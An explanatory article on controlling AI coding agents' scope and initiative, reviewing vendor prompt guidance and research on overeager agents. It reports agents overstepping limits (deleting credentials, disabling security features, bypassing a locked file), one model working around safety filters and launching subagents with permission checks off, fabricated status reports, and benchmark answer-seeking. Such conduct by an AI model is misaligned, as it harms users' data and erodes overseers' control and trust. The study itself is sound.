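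Anthropic also warns that the block can make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests. This is hard to avoid, because a user who can't answer trivial questions also can't answer important ones. An operator could measure the trade-off by counting the agent's questions, with and without the block, on twenty clear requests and twenty that have two very different readings. Ideally, the block would reduce questions only on the clear requests.

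Settling ambiguities before the user leaves also helps. For hard tasks, Anthropic recommends having Fable 5 work out the scope and ask clarifying questions before it starts. In *Getting the most out of Opus 5.5 in Claude and Claude Code*, Osmani (2026) advises users to hand over the whole task, say what "done" looks like and specify when Claude should stop and ask. An operator could add the autonomy block only after the user has answered Fable 5's questions.

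Anthropic also describes a `send_to_user` tool that lets the agent show the user a message while it continues working. An agent fixing the login test could use it to say that it is treating the dashboard as deliberate. Fable 5 rarely calls the tool unless the system prompt includes instructions on when to use it.

### The scope as the deliverable

Under the second Fable 5.1 block, the scope set by the request or by a plan the user has approved "is the deliverable", and the agent must not "quietly narrow, widen, or swap it".

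Suppose a user asks an agent to update 40 tests to expect the new dashboard. The agent narrows the task if it updates only 31 but reports that the tests now match. It widens the task if it also rewrites the session handling. It replaces the task if it deletes the tests and writes different ones.

Something like a swap happened at Spawn, a company that makes an online game, when it asked GPT-6 Astra to apply fixes from a security review. In *331 posts tagged “claude”*, Willison quotes the company as saying that Astra "made the insecure things secure by turning them off", marking each feature to be turned on again once the fixes were done. Astra added no extra code or needless abstraction, so a rule against over-engineering wouldn't have covered this.

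An agent told only to avoid unrequested changes can comply by doing very little, and one told only to be persistent can keep working on things nobody wanted. Anthropic makes the scope itself the deliverable, so it counts a missing part and an added part as the same kind of failure.

The word "quietly" means the agent can still disagree openly. If it sees a real problem with the task, it should raise it briefly, state its assumptions and carry on. If the user still wants the original task, the agent should deliver all of it. When one part is blocked, the agent should finish the others and say exactly what it left out and why, because scaling the task down is "the user's call". If it thinks some clean-up is worthwhile, it should suggest it at the end instead of doing it.

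If a question comes up partway through, the agent should first do everything that doesn't depend on the answer. Then, if a wrong guess would be unsafe or make the work useless, it should ask; otherwise, it should state its assumption. OpenAI's persistence block for GPT-5 also included an instruction to document assumptions, but made no exception for serious mistakes.

The two blocks partly conflict. Under the second, the agent should check in when different readings of a request would lead to materially different work, but according to the first, the user can't answer. An agent asked for "a report on the German market" might have to decide by itself whether to spend a whole night researching consumer sales or wholesale. The operator could add that in such cases the agent should do the parts common to both readings and then stop.

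All this relies on an honest final report. For Fable 5, Anthropic suggests telling the model to check each claim of progress against a tool result from the same session. Anthropic says this instruction nearly eliminated fabricated status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them, but doesn't say how common such reports were before.

### Fewer extra fixes and test files

Fable 5.1 may do more than the user asked when it builds an open-ended feature. It may fix nearby code, extend behaviour the task didn't mention, or save more test files than the change needs. Anthropic supplies a separate instruction for this, which is more precise than its older advice against over-engineering:

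- The agent leaves an existing bug alone unless the requested feature can't work without a fix, and reports it as a follow-up.
- If the task is ambiguous, it builds the reading that the wording and surrounding code best support, and doesn't also build for the others.
- It may check its work however it likes, but shouldn't turn its temporary checks into permanent tests.
- Where tests belong in the project, it writes roughly one for each stated behaviour.

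To keep the agent from narrowing the task, Anthropic ends the instruction with a reminder that the limits apply only to extras and that the agent must still implement everything the task asks for.

Anthropic reports that unrequested additions and saved test code "drop substantially with no measurable change in task success". This is better evidence than most of the initiative prompts have, because it covers both the unwanted behavior and the possible harm to task success from fixing it. But Anthropic gives no figures, so a substantial drop could be a third or nine-tenths. "No measurable change" may mean only that the test was too small to detect one, since coding agents' scores vary by a few points between identical runs. An operator can easily repeat the comparison by counting changed files and completed tasks with and without the instruction.

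### Opus 5 and checks it doesn't need

Claude Opus 5, which came out six weeks after Fable 5, also tends to expand tasks. It may add steps or apply its own judgement about what the task should be. The sample text in Anthropic's guide to the model resembles the second Fable 5.1 block. It tells Claude to deliver what the user asked for "at the scope intended", mention a better approach in a sentence if there is one, and continue with the original task.

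Opus 5 also checks its own work without being told to, so an instruction such as "include a final verification step" makes it check too much. Anthropic recommends deleting these instructions, along with any separate verification steps in the harness, and says that this saves tokens with no loss in quality. Adding a rule against doing too much might not have removed this unwanted work.

For long runs on Fable 5, Anthropic recommends explicit checks at set intervals by subagents that start with a fresh context, because these tend to find more than the model's self-criticism. Its sample text for Opus 5, by contrast, forbids using subagents to double-check the model's work. A team that runs both models from one shared prompt will therefore get either too few checks from Fable 5 or too many from Opus 5.

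### Effort levels with the same names

An operator also can't safely copy an effort setting from one model to the next. Anthropic warns that the same level name doesn't mean the same amount of thinking across models, and tells developers to test every level again on Fable 5.1 even if they already tested them on Fable 5.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5* reports that, in Anthropic's testing, Opus 5.5 at medium effort matched or beat Opus 5 at high effort on coding and knowledge work. Anthropic also lowered the default effort from high to medium, so an application that never sets the level drops to medium when it switches from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5.

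| Model | Recommended starting level | How its levels compare | Effect on initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | High | Lower levels often beat earlier models at xhigh | More context gathering and tidying at higher levels |
| Fable 5.1 | High | Medium roughly matches Fable 5 at lower cost | Searches less and relies more on memory at low |
| Fable 5.2 | High | Low comes close to Fable 5.1 at higher levels | Stops early more often at low and medium |

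The last column shows why it is useful to test more than accuracy. An operator who moves from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 might see similar scores at low effort and choose that level to save money. That could work well on short tasks, but on long ones the agent may start handing work back unfinished. Anthropic recommends adding its text about finishing the task to any agent that runs at low or medium effort. A useful test would run the same long tasks at each effort level and record early stops, unrequested changes and searches as well as the score.

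On Anthropic's internal coding tests, raising the effort level from high to xhigh improved Fable 5.2's scores only slightly and used many more tokens. Anthropic suggests mixing levels within a job, for example by using medium while the model plans with the user and a higher level when it works unattended.

### Caution and ownership in Fable 5.2

By November 2026, with Fable 5.2, Anthropic was paying more attention to agents that hold back. The model sometimes stops before finishing a long task and lists what remains or offers to continue, or it stops at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. It may also ask for approvals it doesn't need or put off routine work, which Anthropic describes as caution "piling up".

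Some of that caution can come from outside the system prompt. Anthropic's remedies for Fable 5.2 include removing lines from the notes and rules that agents carry with them. For Fable 5, it had recommended letting the agent save lessons from earlier runs, including corrections. Those lessons could easily become lopsided, because the agent can record a user's complaint about an unapproved release but may record nothing about the many routine edits that nobody minded. An operator could limit this by pairing each new restriction with a note of what the agent may do freely.

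Anthropic has separate guidance on approvals for products where users approve steps as the agent works or where the system prompt contains approval rules. It also tells developers to change these instructions only in new conversations. The API can reject a request that resumes a stored conversation with an edited system prompt, so a correction for an agent in the middle of a job belongs in the newest message.

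Fable 5.2 is also more reluctant than Fable 5.1 to change nearby code. When it isn't clear whose code it is working on, it tends to add new code to what exists, even if that creates repetition, and to report problems without fixing them. *Anthropic ha descubierto lo que mi madre ya sabía*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, describes Anthropic's remedy, a sentence telling the model that the code is its own. On small programming tasks, Fable 5.2 merged repeated code in about half of its attempts with this sentence and in fewer than one in ten without it. The requested change usually worked either way.

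Anthropic rarely publishes figures for initiative prompts, but it did for this one, and the difference is large enough that chance would be unlikely to explain it even if there were only a few dozen attempts. The sentence changes how much the model does, but the figures don't measure whether a reviewer would welcome the result. Two months earlier, Anthropic had supplied an instruction to stop Fable 5.1 from making much the same kind of nearby fix. An operator who wants tidier code from Fable 5.2 should therefore remove that older instruction, if it is still in the prompt, before adding the ownership sentence.

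Xataka adds that Anthropic advises against the sentence when developers want the model to change as little code as possible. It would be a poor choice for the login test, where a colleague owns part of the code. An agent that believes it owns the whole project has more reason to "correct" the redirect to the dashboard without finding out who put it there.

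## Tests of the advice

A control such as Anthropic's ownership sentence can change an agent's behaviour without improving its results, and any effect it has on either can disappear when the model is upgraded. Outside researchers have tested several of the controls in the vendors' guides for their effect on behaviour, fewer for their effect on results, and very few on both a model and its successor.

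### Permission to change nothing

Coding agents often receive reports of bugs that somebody has already fixed. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle such reports by applying the correct fix to 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified before the agent started. The agent should then have left the code alone, though it could add tests or comments without penalty. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, made needless code changes in 35% to 65% of the tasks.

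The researchers then tried four prompts on two of the models, and also ran each prompt on the original, unfixed bugs.

| Prompt | Sonnet 4.6: needless edits | Sonnet 4.6: real bugs fixed | GPT-5.4 mini: needless edits | GPT-5.4 mini: real bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report alone | 35.0% | 72.0% | 39.5% | 60.8% |
| Order to edit the code | 43.5% | 70.0% | 63.5% | 69.0% |
| Order to reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 71.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% |
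| The same order, with permission to report that the bug is gone and change nothing | 19.5% | 72.5% | 11.5% | 65.5% |

The permission in the last prompt is an escape hatch, and it reduced needless edits without measurably hurting performance on real bugs. Such evidence about results as well as behaviour is rare for an initiative prompt. The order to edit the code, which works much like a blunt version of Anthropic's `default_to_action` block, made both models more likely to change finished work.

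Telling the agent to check first didn't reliably prevent unnecessary edits. In about 80% of runs with either of the last two prompts, Sonnet 4.6 found that the bug was gone, but it often edited the code anyway when the prompt didn't give it permission to stop.

When a bug was only half fixed, the permission made both models more likely to wrongly change nothing. On 150 tasks where a weaker model had left a faulty repair, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 71% of runs with the bug report alone and in 81% with the permission. For GPT-5.4 mini, the share rose from 77% to 94%.

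Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the reports a team gets. In an invented example, 30 of 100 reports describe fixed bugs and 10 describe half-fixed ones. With Sonnet 4.6, the permission would prevent about five needless edits and leave about one more half-fixed bug untouched. That is worthwhile, but a project with many half-fixed bugs might do better without the permission. The tests covered only popular Python projects.

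### Stating the limits of a task

People who ask an agent to tidy a folder rarely list the files it must keep. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 76 harmless requests of this kind, each in two versions that differed only in whether they included a statement of what the user had consented to. In one scenario, given the version without the statement, Sonnet 4.6 deleted every file in the folder, including the only copy of a set of production credentials.

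Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 3 of the 76 scenarios with the block and in 12 without it. Without the block, the count also rose from 0 to 13 for GLM-4.6 and from 3 to 16 for MiniMax-M2.7. All three models ran in Claude Code. The paper's abstract gives the GLM-4.6 figures as a result for "Claude Code", which readers could easily mistake for a result about a Claude model.

The size of the effect is uncertain. When the researchers repeated MiniMax's no-block test with a different random seed, the model overstepped in about 5 scenarios instead of 16. That difference of about 11 is close to the effects they attribute to the block, which range from 9 to 13 scenarios. In a wider set of 500 scenarios that also varied the wording and files, the gap for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. Stating the scope probably restrains agents, but an operator shouldn't expect it to cut overreach by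 three-quarters on ordinary work.

Fixed rules scored each run using logs of the agent's actions and copies of the files from before and after the run. A person checked 50 runs and found no overreach that the rules had missed, but about a quarter of the flagged runs were false alarms, all from one type of scenario.

The harness made a bigger difference than the block. In the 500 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code with its permission checks turned off, and in 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source harness that asks before it continues. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks across the models tested, 75% compared with 70%. Its overreach figures exclude runs that timed out, which may make it look better than it is, but the gap is so wide that this probably doesn't explain all of it. This supports having the harness hold tool calls that could do serious damage,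 instead of relying on a sentence in the prompt.

### Questions treated as orders

Newer models still sometimes treat a question as an order. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real Claude Code sessions, cut each one off partway through, and had another model play the user and write the tool results from there. In tests where the simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions, GPT-5.6 Terra, a smaller relative of GPT-5.6 Sol, edited files in 6 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15, and Kimi K3 in 31.

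The user asked Kimi K3 why it had chosen a silent fallback, which closely resembled the login question. Kimi K3 agreed with the implied criticism, offered to "fix both files" and then edited three files.

The counts include edits to comments and documentation. A human reviewer, who didn't consider such edits important, disagreed with the automated judge in 3 of 10 sampled sessions, so the counts overstate how often the models changed working code. The tests measure the default behaviour that Anthropic's assessment rule for Fable 5 is meant to correct, but they don't test the rule.

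Lim and Neo tested a corrective rule in a different situation, where the agent needed to edit a locked file. With no rule about locked files, each of the three models bypassed the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. An agent could reasonably have taken the lock for a broken setting, so they added a project instruction that forbade editing read-only files or changing their permissions. With that instruction, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never bypassed the lock, but the judge still flagged Kimi K3 in 13 sessions. In one of these, the model acknowledged the rule and concluded that it needed to "work around it".

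The rule changed behaviour a great deal, but the audits didn't score whether the agents delivered the feature. The judge was also a DeepSeek model, which could have favoured or penalised DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Agents can overreach without changing anything. *OverAct* (2026) found that seven models looked up more private information than a request required, and much more when requests were vaguer. Having the agent explicitly remove what it didn't need reduced the excess more than asking it to justify its choices did. Similarly, telling an agent to reproduce a bug did little without permission to leave the code alone.

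### The vendors' own counts of overreach

In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra for business customers, OpenAI reports that unintended outcomes were 89% rarer with the new model than with GPT-5.6 Sol, and 74.7% rarer than with Claude Fable 5.1. The figures come from an internal test in which models operate a computer in difficult business scenarios. Unintended outcomes include exposing confidential information, sharing a dashboard too widely and deleting data.

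If all three models faced the same scenarios, the two percentages imply that Fable 5.1 had about 43% as many unintended outcomes as GPT-5.6 Sol. They don't show how often any of the models had such outcomes. An 89% fall could be from 40% of scenarios to 4.4%, or from 1% to 0.11%, and the difference would matter to a business. The announcement also leaves out the number of scenarios and the scoring rules.

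The comparison is between models, so it provides no evidence about OpenAI's initiative prompts. OpenAI also says that extra confirmation and automated review further improved the results for both models, but it gives no figures, which the claim would need to count as evidence about these controls.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports an automated audit of Mythos 5.1's behaviour. Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards for approved customers. In the audit, it was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints, but somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. A rule with an exception such as "unless the user has approval" may therefore give operators less protection with Mythos 5.1 than with Opus 5.

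Anthropic also monitored the use of Mythos 5.1 inside the company. It found that the model in rare cases worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, and in very rare cases started subagents with permission checks turned off. These cases occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

That rate would be higher if Anthropic had counted tasks instead of completions. If a completion is one model response and a long task takes 300 of them, a rate of 0.01% could mean an incident in up to 3% of long tasks. The true share may be far smaller, since several incidents can occur in one task and most tasks are shorter, but the monitoring could have missed some incidents. Like OpenAI's percentages, the rate describes a model in use and doesn't isolate the effect of any prompt.

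### Asking when the task is unclear

Agents can also overreach by guessing what a vague request means. For *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, leaving out important details. Another copy of GPT-4o played a user who knew the full report. Without encouragement, the coding agents almost never asked that user anything.

The researchers then mixed full and shortened reports and tried three instructions. They told the agent that it could ask if anything was unclear (neutral), that it should check that it had all the necessary information before proceeding (moderate), or that asking questions was critical to success (strong). In the table, the first number in each pair is the percentage of shortened reports on which the agent failed to ask, and the second is the percentage of full reports on which it asked needlessly.

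| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 / 8 | 42 / 10 | 18 / 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81 / 0 | 9 / 24 | 10 / 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97 / 0 | 90 / 2 | 66 / 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31 / 30 | 83 / 8 | 94 / 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57 / 46 | 9 / 95 | 6 / 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

As the prompt encouraged questions more strongly, Claude Sonnet 4 asked more often when it needed to and less often when it didn't, as an operator would hope. Llama mostly just asked more, DeepSeek-V2 asked less, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked. The table counts only questions in an agent's first three turns, so it treats an agent that investigates at length before asking as one that didn't ask.

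In a separate test, the models had to ask the user questions, and every model fixed significantly more of the vaguely reported bugs. The largest relative improvement was 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports. The conditions favored asking, because the simulated user replied at once, had the missing details and could even name the files to change. GPT-4o also removed more technical detail from the reports than real users tend to leave out.

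The Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first, then asked roughly four questions whose answers weren't in it. Qwen asked roughly six, many of them right away, and learned only slightly more. This supports the suggestion that, in the login test, the agent search the project's history before asking whether the dashboard was deliberate.

Later models differ widely in how often they ask the user questions. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions of vaguely specified office tasks and could ask the user questions through a tool. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2 typically asked its first question 43% of the way through its work, and Sonnet 4.5 halfway through. By then a wrong assumption may already have shaped much of the result.

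The newest models do better when the prompt requires them to ask questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks based on real freelance software jobs, each worth at least $4,000. The agents had to clarify the client's requirements, then build the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra's software passed every test in 67% of tasks, Claude Opus 5's in 63% and Claude Fable 5.1's in 60%, although the margins of error overlap.

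Across nine models, those that understood the requirements better after questioning the client also built more working software (a correlation of 0.89). Better questions may not be the cause, because a stronger model is likely to be better at both.

In the original conversations between freelancers and clients, an average of 69% of the requirements that clients revealed after the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. Anthropic's advice to have Fable 5 settle ambiguities before a long run fits this pattern, since most of what a client has left out seems to come up early if someone asks.

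### A visible tool budget

Operators can also tell an agent how many tool calls it has left. Liu and colleagues improved Gemini 2.5 Pro's research results this way under a limit of ten calls per tool. With a limit of 100, they tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on three sets of hard search questions. The running count, together with advice on how to use it, raised accuracy for every model on every set, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points.

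Each gain is small enough to be noise, since each score is an average of only three runs. But all nine comparisons showed a gain, which would be unlikely if the count and advice had no effect. The chance would be about 1 in 500 if the comparisons were independent, which they aren't quite.

The gains probably came more from searching longer than from using searches sparingly. With a limit of 100 searches but no running count, Gemini 2.5 Pro used only about 14 per question before it answered or gave up, so showing it how many remained would give it a reason to continue. The study therefore supports showing a budget to an agent that stops too soon, but it is weak evidence for using a budget to restrain an agent that does too much.

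A stronger model isn't necessarily better at budgeting. Lin and colleagues found only a weak correlation, about 0.35, between how well agents performed their tasks and how well they estimated how much more budget they needed.

### What extra reasoning buys

Both vendors present effort as a way to adjust how much an agent does. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, confirm that it can have a large effect on behaviour. They ran eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, on the same tasks at different effort levels. On SWE-bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve at every level, raising effort from low to xhigh increased the average number of model calls from 14.7 to 28.4 and the cost from $0.27 to $1.24. The extra work could not increase the number of tasks solved, because this comparison included only tasks the model could already solve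 at low effort. Xu and Wu, however, found almost no change in tool calls on routine office queues, so the effect depends heavily on how much freedom the job leaves the agent.

Turning reasoning off isn't a dependable way to save money either. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every reasoning level, it averaged 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort. The extra calls outweighed the savings on reasoning, so the tasks cost more than four times as much with reasoning off.

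Higher effort often solved more tasks in total, but not always. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five tasks at xhigh that it had failed at high, but failed eight that it had solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. The agents attempted each task only once per level, and a check with four runs per task found such reversals about as often as chance would produce them. The result is therefore not evidence that xhigh makes GPT-5.6 Sol worse, but it shows that a user can pay more and still fail a task that a cheaper setting had solved.

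The agents also spent the additional effort differently, checking their own work more at higher levels, whether or not they succeeded. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) describes a similar shift, in which agents can devote less of their reasoning to drawing conclusions and more to fetching information, checking it and recovering from errors.

More effort can also lead an agent to search more widely. In the original SWE-bench Pro, a project's history may contain the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model still tried to find the answer online on 68.2% of tasks at xhigh, and its success rate at that level fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Searching a project's history isn't always a fault, since it is good practice on a real login test. But part of the apparent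 benefit of high effort on this benchmark came from finding the answer rather than working it out.

More thinking doesn't reliably make an agent more restrained either. When asked to clean up a repository, GLM-5.2 passed at a lower effort level. At maximum effort it did more checking, but it also rewrote the project's history and removed a commit that it had to preserve. Gloaguen and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini correctly left already-fixed code alone in 61.5% of cases at low effort and 65.8% at the highest, which was not a significant difference. Giving the same model permission to change nothing raised its rate by 28 points.

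Thinking also takes time, which matters if the situation changes while the model thinks. *LOLPlay* (2026) tested models on 36 tasks in the online game League of Legends. At high effort, GPT-6 Astra took more than twice as long to respond as at low effort and completed a third fewer tasks. The paper notes that this doesn't prove the delay caused the failures, and GPT-5.6 Sol's response times didn't rise steadily with effort.

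Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest level and raising it only when a check shows that the attempt failed. In their tests, this did at least as well as always using the highest level on every model and benchmark, and it was cheaper for most of the proprietary models. But the method requires a check the operator can trust. If the only check were that the login test passes, an agent could meet it even after removing the colleague's dashboard.

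### Whether a prompt survives an upgrade

The evidence is thinnest on whether a control that works today will work on the next model. The best direct comparison for agents comes from Vijayvargiya and colleagues, who gave the same instructions to Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. An operator tuning a prompt for Sonnet 3.5 would have chosen moderate encouragement to ask, with which the agent failed to ask about only 9% of vague reports. With the same prompt, Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 42%. Sonnet 4 was better at judging when to ask, but it needed the stronger instruction.

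Behaviour that the prompt never mentions poses a different risk. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for code explanations, travel advice and product descriptions, then tested models with prompts that stated only some of them. The models met 41% of the unstated requirements almost perfectly anyway, so a developer would have had no reason to notice that the prompt left them out.

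The researchers then compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. When a newer version replaced an older one, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. Compared with a version released three months earlier, one version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. These results match OpenAI's warning that GPT-4.1 fills in fewer unstated rules than older models did.

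Putting every requirement in the prompt isn't a good solution either. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 met a requirement 98.7% of the time on average when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. Automatically searching for which requirements to include improved Llama's accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. OpenAI later reported a similar benefit from leaner prompts for GPT-5.6.

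These models are old, and they wrote single replies instead of working as agents. Models may also handle an unstated rule about layout differently from one about deleting files. The study therefore gives only indirect support for stating an agent's limits before an upgrade, and it did not measure how often such limits fail.

More detailed instructions can be less stable when the model is updated. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) covers tests in which models judged how relevant search results were. In nearly every model family, a prompt with a detailed rubric led to many more new errors after updates than a simpler prompt did. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping the full list of requirements outside the prompt and testing each new model against all of them, including those the old model met without being told. For an agent, that list could include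 the login question, with a check on whether the agent edited anything.
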